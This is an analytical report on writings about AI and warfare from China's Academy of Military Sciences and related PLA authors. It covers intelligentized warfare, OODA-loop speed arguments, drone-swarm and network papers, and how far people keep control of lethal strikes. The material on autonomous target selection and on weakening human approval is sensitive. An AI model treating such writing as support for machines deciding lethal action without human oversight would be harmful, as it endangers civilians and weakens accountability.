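# Writings on AI and warfare from the Systems Engineering Research Institute of China's Academy of Military Sciences

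## The institute, its authors and what their articles can show

The Systems Engineering Research Institute (军事科学院系统工程研究院) is a technical institute of the Academy of Military Sciences, the highest research body of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. It joined the Academy in 2017, when a reform brought several engineering and scientific institutes into the same organisation as the officers who write the PLA's doctrine. PLA writers expect a form of war in which AI shapes sensing, decision and action. They call it intelligentized warfare (智能化战争). CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* describes it as the last of three phases of modernization, after mechanization and informatization.

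The institute's engineers presumably have views on that kind of war and on how far to trust machines in it, but those views are hard to find in print. Many bodies in and around the PLA publish on the subject in much the same vocabulary, and a newspaper article may give its authors' names without their units. In this report, "institute article" therefore means only a text whose byline or author note names the institute. Texts from elsewhere in the Academy, or by an officer whose unit is unknown, are treated as context.

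### The Academy and its reform

The Academy dates from 1958. Its basic job is to write what Western armies call doctrine, the internal guidelines for using military force at every level of war. Joel Wuthnow of the US National Defense University describes this role in *China’s “New” Academy of Military Science* (China Brief, January 2019). The Academy also drafts China's defence white papers. It reports to the Central Military Commission, China's highest military command body, which Xi Jinping chairs.

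Xi's reforms reached the Academy in their second round. The first round, in late 2015 and 2016, created a joint command structure and two new support forces. The second, which the PLA completed in 2017, restructured the forces below that level, along with military education and research. Six institutes moved into the Academy from the PLA's old general departments: those for systems engineering, defence science and technology innovation, military medicine, chemical defence, defence engineering and military law. Wuthnow describes the six as mainly technical, though that description does not fit the military law institute well. The Academy's new president, Yang Xuejun, was an engineer who had run the National University of Defense Technology. The same reform lowered the Academy's bureaucratic grade by one level, but the Academy kept its direct line to the Commission.

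The people who wrote doctrine had little contact with the people who built things, and the reformers wanted to change that. The effect was visible in the 2013 edition of *Science of Military Strategy*, one of the Academy's best-known books, which had almost nothing on AI, robotics or big data in strategy. During an inspection in May 2018, Xi called for closer integration of military theory and technology, according to Xinhua's *Xi demands high-level research institutions for strong military* (2018). The Academy has since presented itself as a scientific power. In Peking University's *军事科学院简介* (2021), a copy of the Academy's own profile, it claims 25 members of China's two national academies of science and engineering, six national key laboratories and more than 200 military and provincial ones. The profile lists information systems and equipment technology alongside the Academy's older strengths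 in strategy.

The Academy's theorists work at the War Institute (战争研究院), which the PLA formed in 2017 from existing Academy departments. A second institute took over the study of political work. The Systems Engineering Research Institute is on the technical side, along with the National Defense Science and Technology Innovation Institute (国防科技创新研究院). It is less clear how those two divide the work. Wuthnow lists both without separating their tasks, and the names are little help, since "systems engineering" can cover almost any large military project. He does mention that the Systems Engineering Research Institute set up a joint research centre in 2018 with the China Aerospace Academy of Systems Science and Engineering, which has a confusingly similar name.

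A paper's subject is a poor guide to who wrote it, even for telling theorists from engineers. The War Institute has its own Joint Operations Lab Center, which developed new ways of simulating joint campaigns in computer-assisted wargames. An unsigned paper that models campaigns could easily have come from there rather than from the Systems Engineering Research Institute.

It is also uncertain how much the merger changed. People at the Academy told Wuthnow that scholars still worked largely in their own communities, at scattered sites in and outside Beijing, and he found few examples of cooperation between institutes. That was less than two years after the reform, and this may have changed since. He suggested watching for papers co-written by experts from different institutes. Until such papers appear, the institute's place on the organisation chart is weak evidence that its engineers contribute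 to doctrine.

### Yu Quan and Li Deyi

China Daily's *Yu Quan* (2022) confirms that Yu was a researcher at the institute and also describes Yu as director of the Key Laboratory of Information System Security. Yu's other positions are mostly in communications and network security, including one at a marine communication research centre in Qingdao. This suggests that the institute works on military networks, though the evidence comes from only one person's career.

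Each article's affiliation has to be checked, because a person's name is not enough to attribute it to the institute. According to the same biography, Yu is also a professor at five universities and honorary dean of schools at two more, and a paper by Yu could appear under any of these affiliations. A paper signed from Fudan University would not count as an institute article merely because its author also holds a post at the Academy.

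Li Deyi's affiliation is harder to determine. Li is one of China's most prominent AI scientists, known for mathematical models of uncertainty and for self-driving cars. Li's many publications would be relevant if Li held a post at the institute, but the biographies do not establish this. Zhejiang Online interviewed Li in December 2016 and listed the presidency of the Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence, the honorary presidency of the Chinese Institute of Command and Control, and part-time chairs at Tsinghua University and the PLA's National Defence University. That was before the reform, so the list could not have included a post at the institute in its present form. The later biography in Hangzhou Dianzi University's *李德毅* (2019) adds the rank of major general and a senior position at the National Natural Science Foundation, but it does not mention the institute either.

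Short biographies of this kind leave things out. The 2016 one omits Li's military rank, for instance, although he is unlikely to have first become a general at 72. Li may therefore have held a post that neither biography mentions. The 2016 interview would be of little use here in any case, because Li talked about driverless buses, face recognition at railway stations and tractors that plough by satellite navigation, and did not discuss war.

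The institute also has several English names, so a search for one misses the others. China Daily writes "System Engineering Research Institute", Wuthnow writes "System Engineering Institute", and "Institute of Systems Engineering" is in use too. Papers from before 2017 would carry the names of whatever bodies their authors then belonged to. Press reports often credit the Academy without identifying an institute, as in 2024, when news outlets reported that Academy researchers had built a military tool on Llama, a language model from the American company Meta.

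### Newspapers, theory journals and technical journals

PLA authors write about AI in three main kinds of outlet, and each gives a reader different help with attribution.

PLA Daily, the armed forces' newspaper, has a "military forum" page (军事论坛) for short opinion pieces. The page for 7 May 2020 (PLA Daily 2020) includes a piece on the dangers of using AI in war. Its author describes a series of risks in a paragraph each, with no data or references, and it is easy to read too much into pieces like this.

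Another PLA Daily page, *掌握强军打赢的科学方法论* (2019), roughly "mastering the scientific method for building a strong army and winning", appeared on 1 October that year. It carries several signed articles and five short statements by military researchers, but gives no affiliation for anyone. One of the five, Yao Jian, praises the fusion of theory and technology, which was the watchword of the Academy's reform. Another, Wu Yongliang, recalls moving from a grassroots unit to a research post. These statements are not enough to place any of the five at the Academy, since a slogan that Xi had endorsed could come from any PLA research office.

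The Academy publishes *China Military Science*, which prints longer theoretical work. Its articles are more considered than newspaper columns. However, writing for the journal does not prove that an author works at the Academy, and an Academy author could just as well belong to the War Institute as to the Systems Engineering Research Institute.

Technical journals print methods and results, and they are by far the most useful for attribution because they record where authors work. Tong and Huang (2024), in *Offensive and defensive operations and future trends of intelligent warfare*, give their address as the Southwest Technology and Engineering Research Institute in Chongqing, which takes the article off the list of candidates. The article appeared in *National Defense Technology* (国防科技) and is rather theoretical for a technical journal. It discusses the relation of attack to defence from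 what they call systematic, dialectical and cognitive viewpoints.

*智能决策在军事体系工程的研究综述* (Wang, Dou and colleagues, 2025) is closer to the usual technical form. It reviews how machine learning and mathematical optimization can help to design, model and evaluate large military systems. It appeared in the systems engineering section of the journal *Systems Engineering and Electronics*, so a careless search for the institute would include it, but the lead author is at the National University of Defense Technology. Two of the six authors have other addresses, which would need a separate check. The journal received the manuscript in May 2023 and published it in August 2025. Apart from any revisions, the paper therefore reflects PLA thinking from about two years before publication, which matters because AI changes quickly.

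None of the four texts qualifies as an institute article on present evidence:

| Text | Date and outlet | Subject | Where the authors work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shao Longfei and Dong Xiaowei, in PLA Daily | October 2019, newspaper | How AI changes the way wars are won | Unknown |
| Forum piece in PLA Daily | May 2020, newspaper | Risks of AI in war | Unknown |
| Tong and Huang | 2024, *National Defense Technology* | Attack and defence in intelligentized warfare | Another institute, in Chongqing |
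| Wang and colleagues | 2025, *Systems Engineering and Electronics* | Decision-making software for designing military systems | National University of Defense Technology (lead author) |

The list of confirmed institute articles on AI and warfare is therefore empty for now, but the institute's researchers may still have written on the subject. Their articles are most likely to be in technical journals such as the *Journal of Command and Control* and *Strategic Study of CAE*, the journal of the Chinese Academy of Engineering. The only way to find out how many there are is to search the journals' author notes for the institute's Chinese name and all its English names.

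### What a reader may infer

Nothing in these outlets is official doctrine. The PLA issues doctrine as internal regulations, and Wuthnow wrote in China Brief that he expected the generation then in preparation to be mostly secret. An author with access to a secret programme is unlikely to get permission to describe it. Other authors can make bold forecasts about autonomous weapons while knowing nothing about the ones the PLA is building.

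Authors also write under political supervision. During the 2018 inspection, Xi told the Academy that Party leadership must extend "throughout the whole process and all aspects of military research work", Xinhua reported. Someone who doubts a policy has good reason to keep the doubt out of print, so published agreement is weak evidence of belief. Two months after Xi had called for combining theory and technology, an Academy scholar argued for their "deep integration" in *Qiushi*, the Party's main theoretical journal. The scholar may have believed it, but the article is better evidence of what Xi wanted than of what people at the Academy thought.

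Writers can get round the constraint by writing about other countries. In December 2014 Zhao Xiaozhuo, also an Academy scholar, praised the US military for building new technology into its doctrine. The PLA reorganised the Academy for that purpose in 2017, so Zhao's praise now looks like advice, though that is easy to read into the essay with hindsight. Most Chinese articles about the US military carry no coded message and are written simply to inform officers about their most capable rival.

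Shao and Dong's 2019 article in PLA Daily is a fair test of how much a single text can show. They argue that intelligentized war is beginning to appear. They expect AI to enter every stage of command, analyse large amounts of intelligence, and support decisions or make them autonomously. They think it may eventually lead to machines commanding machines. They end by urging readers to seize the initiative while this kind of war is still in its starting stage.

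Two named authors presented autonomous decisions by machines as a normal part of future command, and the editors of the armed forces' newspaper printed this on the seventieth anniversary of the People's Republic, so it was evidently an acceptable thing to say. The article's closing appeal suggests, less certainly, that the two authors did not think the PLA had already secured a lead.

Shao and Dong write that the armies of "various countries" have proposed and tested swarms of drones, but they name no Chinese unit, weapon or exercise, so their article is not evidence that the PLA had tested a swarm. A forecast that machines will make some decisions is also not evidence of a policy to let them. If an author note did place the two at the institute, it would show only that people there held these views and could publish them, and the institute's own position would still be unknown.

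Pollpeter and Kerrigan (2021), in *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare*, a study for the American research organisation CNA, reconstruct the PLA's concept from articles by many Chinese writers. A larger sample helps because an idea that recurs among authors in different units is less likely to be one officer's personal interest. Repetition still has the weakness already seen in the *Qiushi* article, since authors may all be following the same speech.

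Purchasing records are a useful check on the articles because a buyer describing a product to suppliers has less reason to repeat slogans than an officer writing for a newspaper. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul examined thousands of requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024, and found that it wanted AI for decision support, sensors and combining data from many sources. But a request does not show that a working system was delivered. It also seldom explains how commanders mean to use the system or how far they would trust it, so outsiders still need the articles for that.

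## Intelligentized and algorithmic warfare

PLA authors often use the term "intelligentized warfare" but define it loosely. Pollpeter and Kerrigan drew on 52 Chinese articles for their CNA study, more than a quarter of them by Academy authors, and found no agreed definition. This section has no institute article to cite, so it takes its definitions from other Chinese authors, many of whose affiliations are unknown.

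### What makes a war intelligentized

The most usable test of whether a new form of war exists comes from a 20 June article in PLA Daily (2019) by a contributor of unknown affiliation. The author treats a form of war as a historical stage with three elements: the technology of its main weapons, the way armies organise, and the way they fight. In this account, a change in the weapons is decisive and drives changes in the other two, but a new form of war exists only when all three have changed in kind.

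By that test, intelligentized warfare had not yet arrived in 2019. The same author thought recent wars were moving towards the advanced stage of informatized warfare, with "intelligent" features becoming clearer. Shao and Dong took the bolder view that intelligentized warfare was already beginning.

Iida Masafumi (2020), writing for Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, summarises how the Academy's 2013 *Science of Military Strategy* explains the earlier stages. In that account, war has three ingredients: matter, energy and information. Armies won mechanized wars by using matter and energy to destroy the enemy's people and equipment. Information technology then let armies find targets and coordinate forces through networks, which is the core of informatized warfare. Intelligentized warfare keeps the weapons and the networks, and gives software part of the work of interpreting information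 and deciding what to do.

A contributor to PLA Daily (2020), also of unknown affiliation, summarized the last step in a slogan on 11 February that year, writing that informatized war has "people in the loop" and intelligentized war has "data in the loop". The slogan contrasts relying mainly on human intelligence with relying mainly on flows of data. It does not settle whether a person must approve each strike, which is the usual meaning of "human in the loop".

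Automation is harder to separate from intelligentization. In a PLA Daily article of 18 May 2021, Li Shihua, Zhang Zhichang and Cao Xinhu, whose units are unknown, sort intelligent weapons into three types. A "rule-based" weapon carries out tasks by preset rules, an "adaptive" one works from the commander's intent, and a "deliberative" one adjusts its own operations to fit a larger concept. Their scheme is too broad, because the rule-based type includes a gun that fires at anything approaching above a certain speed, which engineers could build long before modern AI. It would make more sense to count only adaptive and deliberative weapons as intelligent, since adaptive weapons are the first type where people give the machine an aim and it has to work out the steps.

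Owning drones is not enough either. A contributor to PLA Daily (2021) wrote on 21 July that in the 2020 war over Nagorno-Karabakh, Azerbaijan attacked with reconnaissance, armed and suicide drones, while Armenia answered with its own drones, mobile counter-drone systems and shoulder-fired missiles. But a person can fly a drone by remote control from take-off to impact, in which case the equipment is new but people still make every decision. According to Iida, PLA writers expect a much larger change, in which drones do most of the fighting at the front while people move to the rear to direct campaigns and strategy.

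Some Chinese scholars doubt that there is a new stage. Jia Zifang and Wang Dong (2020), civilians at China Foreign Affairs University and Peking University, argue that AI improves individual units, allows looser and more resilient networks between them, and speeds up decisions. These changes make an informatized force better at what it already does, so they call the result informatized war based on intelligent units.

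Jia and Wang's argument rests partly on the doubtful premise that current AI is a tool for processing data by explicit rules. Li, Zhang and Cao point out that machine learning does not follow traditional programming rules and that people cannot fully explain what it learns. But Jia and Wang's conclusion can still hold without this premise, because even very capable software would need the sensors, links and weapons of an informatized force. Whether using such software counts as a new form of war then depends on how much armies reorganise around it, which a definition cannot settle in advance.

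### Algorithmic warfare

"Intelligentized warfare" refers to a stage in the development of warfare. "Algorithmic warfare" is the claim that the side with better algorithms, data and computing power wins because it decides faster. One can accept that there is such a stage without accepting this claim.

The Pentagon made the English phrase "algorithmic warfare" familiar when it set up an "Algorithmic Warfare" team in 2017, better known as Project Maven, to apply AI to drone video. PLA theorists have a related idea, "algorithm games" (算法博弈). Brent Eastwood's *A Smarter Battlefield?* (2019) reports that they hope such concepts will give troops a better picture of the battlefield and a cognitive advantage over the enemy, and reduce the fog of war.

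The February 2020 PLA Daily article explains more concretely what data, computing power and algorithms do. Data comes from satellites, drones, underwater sensors and electronic reconnaissance, and machines do most of the cleaning, searching and pattern recognition while people assist. Computing power then connects isolated records and lets software recognise targets in images, text and sound. Algorithms turn the results into judgements that commanders and weapons can use. In the article, this process is meant to support the whole OODA loop (observing, orienting, deciding and acting). The aim is to win "control of intelligence" (制智权), a term modelled on the Chinese one for control of the air.

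"Better" is ambiguous in this definition. Li, Zhang and Cao expect armies to develop ways of fighting against AI, including feeding it deceptive data and attacking its algorithms. The algorithm that is fastest in a laboratory could be the easiest to fool, so the side using it could lose.

### The argument from speed

The case for bringing AI into the PLA can be set out in four steps. PLA authors tend to assert them separately, so this is a reconstruction:

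1. AI shortens the OODA loop.
2. The side with the shorter loop gains the initiative.
3. Advantage therefore moves from platforms, such as ships and aircraft, to data, algorithms and computing power.
4. The PLA must therefore integrate AI across its forces.

A contributor of unknown affiliation to PLA Daily (2021) explained on 18 March how the shortening might work in a precision strike. Such a strike involves finding and identifying the target, tracking it, firing, and assessing the effect. AI would help most in the first stage. Large numbers of unmanned sensors would cover the blind spots of older reconnaissance systems, and software would match the sensors' reports with open sources, recognise individual targets and predict their movements. The contributor cites the American search for Osama bin Laden, crediting its success to big-data analysis. This is a poor example, since the usual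 account gives most of the credit to years of work tracing a courier.

The mechanism is plausible, but the time saved depends on which stage is slow. Suppose a strike takes ten minutes and finding the target takes eight of them. Software that finds the target ten times faster cuts the total to 2.8 minutes. If finding the target takes only two of the ten minutes, the same software cuts the total to 8.2 minutes, because the missile still has to fly and someone may still have to approve the shot.

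Li, Zhang and Cao partly answer this by arguing that there is now so much battlefield data that decisions based on a commander's experience alone are "dull and slow". On this view, an army needs AI just to process the data from its own sensors. This is a better argument than the one about seconds saved, but they also say that commanders will face incomplete information and unclear rules of engagement, and faster processing does not solve those problems.

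### Five wars and their OODA times

Li, Zhang and Cao support the argument with a series of figures but give no source for them. The last column is simple arithmetic on their numbers.

| War | OODA time given | Change from the previous war |
|---|---|---|
| Gulf War, 1991 | About 3 days | |
| Kosovo, 1999 | About 3 hours | 24 times shorter |
| Afghanistan, 2001 | 19 minutes | About 9.5 times shorter |
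| Iraq, 2003 | 10 minutes | 1.9 times shorter |
| Nagorno-Karabakh, 2020 | Near real time | No number given |

These figures probably do not all measure the same thing. Three days could be the time needed to plan a round of air raids, while ten minutes seems more like the time between spotting one target and hitting it. No start or end points are given for these periods, and it is unclear whether each figure is an average or a record.

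The entry for 2020 describes drones that carry both the sensor and the weapon, so one aircraft can find a target and strike it almost at once, without the delay of passing the target to another unit. The entry excludes the hours a drone may spend searching beforehand, and it doesn't show how fast either army's headquarters made decisions.

Even if the figures were comparable, they would be weak evidence about AI, because the fall from three days to ten minutes had happened by 2003, before the modern wave of machine learning. Better communications, satellite navigation, guided weapons and drones are more likely causes. These belong to informatized warfare, so the table fits Jia and Wang's view at least as well as that of Li and colleagues.

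By these figures, AI can also save little time, because a ten-minute cycle can be shortened by ten minutes at most. Further gains would have to come from handling many more targets at once, which the series does not measure.

The figures can reasonably support only the claim that armies with good sensors and networks can now strike some exposed targets much sooner than in 1991. The link between faster strikes and victory is weaker. The United States had a 19-minute cycle in Afghanistan, if the figure is right, and was still fighting there almost twenty years later.

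### From speed to a policy for the PLA

The idea that the faster side gains the initiative goes back to John Boyd, the American air force officer who devised the OODA loop. If one side acts again before the other has understood its last move, the slower side keeps responding to a situation that no longer exists.

Speed helps only if the faster side can see what it is attacking. On the same PLA Daily page as the OODA figures, Lu Feng and Liu Zhichao, whose affiliations are also unknown, recommend hiding and dispersing troops. They write that Yugoslav forces used mountains and forests in 1999 to preserve more than 80 percent of their strength through 78 days of NATO bombing. They give no source for that number, and it may be too high. If it is roughly right, a three-hour cycle did little against troops the bombers could not find. Lu and Liu's advice also requires speed, since troops must scatter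 before the enemy completes another OODA loop.

Speed can be dangerous as well as insufficient. The May 2020 contributor to PLA Daily worries that faster decisions on one side leave the other less time to respond, which makes striking first more tempting and misjudgment more likely. Jia and Wang, by contrast, expect AI to strengthen the conventional deterrence of great powers without upsetting the stability that rests on nuclear weapons. The disagreement is about whether conventional and nuclear forces stay separate. The PLA Daily author imagines an AI system that identifies missile silos and aircraft carriers as soon as war begins. Jia and Wang's view holds only if both sides trust their nuclear forces to survive an attack guided by such a system.

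The shift from platforms to algorithms is overstated if it means that platforms matter less. The data sources that the February 2020 author lists are mostly carried by platforms, such as satellites and drones. Jia and Wang also expect AI to make unmanned units cheaper, which would be a reason to buy more of them. The PLA's own slogans are consistent with this. Chai Wen-chung and Hsieh Pei-shiue (2024), of Taiwan's Institute for National Defense and Security Research, describe a policy of developing mechanization, informatization and intelligentization together.

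That leaves the conclusion that the PLA must use AI everywhere. Some officers think the change in warfare will happen regardless. Colonel Liu Xiaoguang of the PLA Army Training Centre, which is not part of the institute, bases an article on its "inevitability" (Liu (2023), in *The New Evolution of Warfare*). The May 2020 PLA Daily contributor instead describes a prisoner's dilemma in which each great power adopts risky systems because none dares to fall behind. This explains why armies might all adopt AI, but it does not show that AI will make them safer or stronger.

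The PLA could instead adopt AI selectively. Chai and Hsieh think American technology restrictions and other obstacles will keep China behind in military AI in the short term. They expect the PLA to compensate by concentrating on particular fields or by combining existing equipment in new tactics. This seems more sensible for a force with limited chips and data than trying to speed up every unit, since a supply depot, for example, may gain little from making a decision ten seconds sooner.

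### What a systems engineer adds

An army has many OODA loops, although theorists often write as if it had only one. A systems engineer has to deal with thousands of connected parts. The architecture sets out which sensors, command posts and weapons exist and how they connect. Interfaces set the formats and rules for exchanging data. If a drone recognises a tank in one second but the artillery's computer cannot read its coordinates, the faster recognition is wasted. Models and tests show whether the arrangement works, ideally before the army has to use it in a war.

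At least some PLA researchers want theory to go through this process. In PLA Daily (2019), Yao Jian, who trained as an engineer and whose unit is unknown, called for researchers to combine concept development with operational experiments. Jiang, Jin and colleagues (2022) describe software built at the National University of Defense Technology and group the scientific problems of defence systems engineering into modelling, evaluation and prediction. In their review, Wang and colleagues also cover requirements, design and management. They say machine learning can find relations among many parameters but depends on data.

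No technical paper from the institute has been confirmed. The closest match in subject is *Research on Dynamic Evolution Model and Method of Communication Network* by Lu, Chen and colleagues (2021), from the National University of Defense Technology. It studies how a fighting force's network changes when an enemy keeps destroying its communications.

They build on an American model in which an OODA loop is literally a loop in a network. A sensor detects a target and passes the information to a decider, which directs a weapon back at the target. To measure the network, an analyst makes a matrix with a row and a column for every node, entering 1 where a link runs from one node to another and 0 elsewhere. The largest eigenvalue of this matrix is 0 if there are no closed loops, 1 if there is a single loop, and greater than 1 if loops overlap. Lu and colleagues object that this measure cannot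 count the loops that produce real combat effect, and that it ignores how capable the components are, so a loop through a broken-down radar scores the same as any other.

Their own model starts from a war game between a Red and a Blue force. It generates a hierarchy of command posts, then attaches sensors and attacking units to the lowest level. Next it inserts communication relays and removes the direct links, so that all traffic passes through the relays. The number of links per relay follows a mixture of two distributions:

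F = λ × F(Poisson) + (1 − λ) × F(power law)

A Poisson distribution gives most relays a similar number of links, while a power law creates a few heavily connected hubs. The parameter λ sets the balance between the two. Hubs connect a network efficiently, but losing one does a lot of damage. Lu and colleagues then simulated continuous attacks on the relays and concluded that their construction was sound. Their war-game data recorded the structure of Red's network but no detailed parameters for any weapon or platform, so the model is much better suited to studying which connections survive than to predicting who would win.

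The paper closest to the Systems Engineering Research Institute by affiliation is *Multi-UAV Redeployment Optimization Based on Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Geng and colleagues, 2023), which studies how a swarm of drones should rearrange itself after losing some of its members. One of its authors is at the Academy's Defense Innovation Institute, a different body, and four are at Beihang University.

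Their method works on two levels. Within each group, a deep Q-network learns by trial and error to estimate the future reward of every available move, and chooses the move with the highest estimate. Between groups, a method called QMIX combines the separate estimates into one score for the swarm. QMIX requires that this score never fall when an individual estimate rises:

∂Q(total) / ∂Q(i) ≥ 0

Each decision-maker can then pick its own best move, and together these choices give the highest team score. The resulting formation may still be poor, because the estimates may be wrong. Wu and colleagues tested the method in a Python simulation and report that it was effective in a case study. The simulation is a reasonable first test of an algorithm, but it is far from a trial with real aircraft, weather and jamming.

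Both papers are about keeping a force working after losses. This may matter more than a few minutes' advantage in the first exchange, but the argument from speed barely covers it.

Other engineers work on decision support. Xiong Yuhan and Li Xiong (2025), whose affiliation is unknown, write that current combat simulations interpret events too late and cannot update their physical models. They propose a "digital twin" of the battlefield, a four-layer simulation that keeps correcting itself with incoming data. Jiao Pengbo and colleagues (2026), also of unknown affiliation, review software that recommends operational plans by searching options, reasoning from knowledge or learning from examples.

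Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Design of large language model application of data middle platform*, present a language model for command and control. This paper also has no confirmed link to the institute. In one sample exchange, a user asks how a commander normally reaches a decision, and the model's answer lists analysing the enemy, judging the situation and then drawing up a plan. This is textbook knowledge. A harder test would give the model an incomplete picture of a battle and an opponent trying to deceive it, then compare its plans with those of experienced staff officers.

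## Human-machine teaming and human control of weapons

A language model that drafts plans for a commander does not settle who decides. PLA authors mostly write that people will stay in charge, but they can mean any of three things:

- People should set the aims of a war, including when to start and stop fighting.
- People should command operations, deciding which forces do what.
- A person should approve each strike.

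Someone can accept one of these claims without accepting the others. For example, an officer can believe that people should choose a war's aims and plan its campaigns, and still want an air defence battery to fire by itself.

No confirmed institute article makes any of these claims, so the views of the institute's researchers are unknown. The best evidence from the Academy comes from three authors whose institute is unknown.

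### Three Academy authors on command

In *PLA's Perception about the Impact of AI on Military Affairs*, Iida examines what PLA writers call human-machine collaborative decision-making, in which officers and AI share the work of command. The articles Iida covers include one by Yuan Yun, Gao Dongming and Zhang Yujun of the Academy, published in PLA Daily in April 2019.

Yuan and colleagues divide command into tactical, campaign and strategic levels. At the tactical level, they expect AI to take the central role, including choosing targets and authorising attacks, because it reacts much faster than people. They want command systems to hold this authority in air, missile and network defence. They still want people to take direct command when an action is politically sensitive, has a special objective or takes place in a complex environment.

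In a campaign, Yuan and colleagues would give AI part of the planning, the assignment of duties, the selection of targets and the allocation of resources. In strategy, AI would only assist. People would decide when to start and end combat and would control weapons that can cause mass casualties. Yuan and colleagues want people to keep the final decision on such matters even if AI improves rapidly.

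These authors firmly hold that people should set the aims of war. They only partly agree that people should command operations, and they reject a general rule that people must approve each strike. But their exceptions are wide enough that a cautious commander could keep people in charge of nearly every strike in a city, where most fighting is complex and much of it is politically sensitive.

According to Iida, Yuan and colleagues would hand tactical decisions to machines because people are too slow. Their reason for keeping strategic decisions in human hands is less clear. The unreliability of today's AI cannot be the only reason, since they would keep people in charge even if AI became much better. Party control is a plausible reason, because the PLA is the Communist Party's army and its leaders would be very unlikely to let software start a war. However, Iida does not report that Yuan and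 colleagues made this argument.

### Reasons for keeping people in charge

Ma Rongsheng, whose unit is unknown, argued on ideological grounds in PLA Daily on 4 July 2019 that people remain the "subject" of war. Ma expects machines fighting machines to replace much of the fighting between people, and weapons to coordinate and decide autonomously, but cites Engels's remark that people, not guns, win battles. Ma argues that an intelligent weapon contains human functions that people have transferred to it. By that reasoning, even a weapon that picks its own targets is an extension of human beings, so Ma's principle would not rule out any weapon.

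Ma adds that weapons cannot replace political conviction and fighting spirit. This is somewhat related to Party control, but Ma is discussing what makes troops fight well, not who should authorise a strike.

On the same page Zhang Xuehui, also of unknown affiliation, argues that computers cannot ultimately replace human judgement. Zhang cites Lei Yingfu, a Chinese staff officer who predicted the American landing at Inchon in the Korean War by analysing the forces and assessing General MacArthur's taste for risk. Zhang doubts that a computer simulation alone would have reached the same answer. This was a fair argument for human command in 2019, but it is weaker now that language models can process everything published about a general. One famous success is also little evidence of how often staff officers guess right.

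Practical arguments of this kind weaken as software improves. Many of the doubts that CSET found in 59 Chinese articles from 2020 to 2022 are also practical, such as whether people can predict or control what an AI system will do. Only 20 of the articles had authors from the PLA or its academies. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How China's PLA Could Use Tech Like ChatGPT*, the analyst Baughman reports that PLA writers repeatedly stress the need for a human in the loop. Baughman expects the PLA not to use generative AI more widely on the battlefield until it fully trusts the technology, which implies that it would then loosen human control.

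Legal and ethical reasons for human control would last longer, but they are less prominent in these texts. Some writers in CSET's sample object that AI cannot make value judgements or tell combatants from non-combatants, a distinction that humanitarian law requires. Ma mentions the ethics of war and international law only as subjects that researchers should study. The plainest ethical statement comes from a press briefing at which, according to the vendor site AI CERTs, the Chinese military spokesman Senior Colonel Jiang Bin warned against leaving life-and-death decisions to code. A spokesman has foreign listeners in mind, so his warning is weak evidence of what officers tell each other.

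Li Minghai of the PLA's National Defence University, whom Iida also covers, assigns high-level decisions that need some artistry to people and heavy computation to machines. But Li thinks AI could come to make strategic decisions with no human involvement if neural networks advance far enough.

### Dividing the work

Zhao Xiangang and Lü Cong, who work at the National Defence University's joint operations college rather than at the institute, give the most practical account of teaming. In PLA Daily on 20 April 2023, they discuss crewed and uncrewed vehicles that fight in one formation. The commander sits in one of the crewed vehicles and has to help operate it while planning for the group, assigning tasks and correcting mistakes. Zhao and Lü think this is too much for a person to do unaided.

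They would therefore give software some or even most of the fast, repetitive calculation, including assessing threats, proposing plans and turning the commander's intent into instructions for each drone. The commander would concentrate on high-level decisions and on confirming "key events". They cite a foreign system that lets one air mission commander manage several drones and prompts the commander for confirmation at key decision points. They do not say whether every weapon release counts as a key event.

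Zhao and Lü distinguish three levels of cooperation. A crewed unit may receive a drone's sensor data directly, control the drone's payload as well, or control both its payload and its movements. More control is not always better, they argue, because an artillery unit firing at long range needs the drone's pictures but would be distracted from its own job by flying it. They would leave the flying to a control station in the rear. They judge the arrangements throughout by how well they work, without considering law or ethics.

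Zhang Guangshan and Meng Guangteng, whose affiliation is unknown, wrote more simply in PLA Daily on 24 November 2026 that people make qualitative judgements and machines make quantitative ones. They say AI finds patterns in data within seconds or milliseconds, which frees people for strategic judgement, weighing values and creative thinking. The commander can also give the system an initial hunch, and it may produce the opposite advice or a plan the commander had not considered.

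This approach works better for planning than for strikes. In a strike, two questions come up in the same few seconds: whether a vehicle is a missile launcher, which is mostly a matter of measurement, and whether to hit it while it stands beside a hospital, which is a matter of values. Zhang and Meng do not say who should answer the second question when there is no time to pass it to a person.

*Human-Machine Fusion Intelligent Decision-Making*, a 2025 Chinese technical review whose link to the institute is unconfirmed, classifies decisions as human-led, machine-led or collaborative, depending on the task. It also describes human-machine fusion as an intermediate form between weak and strong AI, which suggests that the balance between people and machines may keep shifting.

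### When an officer approves each target

This is the usual meaning of "human in the loop", and it fits the argument from speed worst of all the arrangements. Suppose, with invented numbers, that software proposes 100 targets an hour and an officer needs two minutes to review each one. After an hour the officer has reviewed 30 and 70 are waiting. A target that joins the queue then would wait 140 minutes for review, and a mobile launcher would probably have moved by that time.

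The force could respond in three ways:

1. It could use more officers. Three would clear only 90 targets an hour, so it needs four. Even four would fall behind in a rush: if 40 targets arrived within ten minutes, they would clear 20.
2. It could cut each review to 36 seconds. That may be enough to glance at a picture, but hardly enough to find out who is in the building next door.
3. It could approve targets in batches. With ten targets in a batch, one officer has six minutes per batch, which is again 36 seconds per target.

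Batches therefore save time only if the officer stops checking every target. The officer then approves a kind of target, and the software chooses the individual targets. A force can end up working this way without anyone deciding to give up human approval.

Two minutes is also a fifth of the ten-minute cycle that Li, Zhang and Cao give for Iraq in 2003. Dong Jianmin, another writer in Iida's study, concludes that decisions by commanders alone will come too late to be much use. The May 2020 contributor to PLA Daily warns that the same pressure for speed may greatly weaken or eliminate human supervision, from tactical plans up to strategic decisions.

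The seriousness of the conflict depends on the target. A missile that flies at 300 metres a second and first appears 20 kilometres away arrives in 67 seconds, too soon for a two-minute review. This supports Yuan and colleagues' preference for automatic air defence, but not automatic attacks on bridges or depots, because there is time to review those attacks.

Yuan and colleagues would accept human approval of individual strikes in politically sensitive, special or complex cases, and Zhao and Lü would accept it at least for key events. None of the five requires it for every strike.

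### When machines choose within set limits

Here an officer sets the area, the time and the type of target, and machines pick individual targets within those limits. An officer who watches and can stop the attack is "on the loop". If nobody is watching, the limits are the only human control.

Zhang Long, Zhu Lianhong and Chen Xin, whose affiliations are unknown, describe something very similar in PLA Daily on 8 December 2026. A commander states a general intent, and planning software breaks it down into tasks with fixed constraints, such as boundaries for movement and areas of silence. The system then publishes the targets to the whole force as a list of tasks. Each unit weighs its own condition, the effort of moving and the risk of being destroyed. The units compare results, and the best-placed unit "claims" the task. If the enemy destroys that unit, another takes over.

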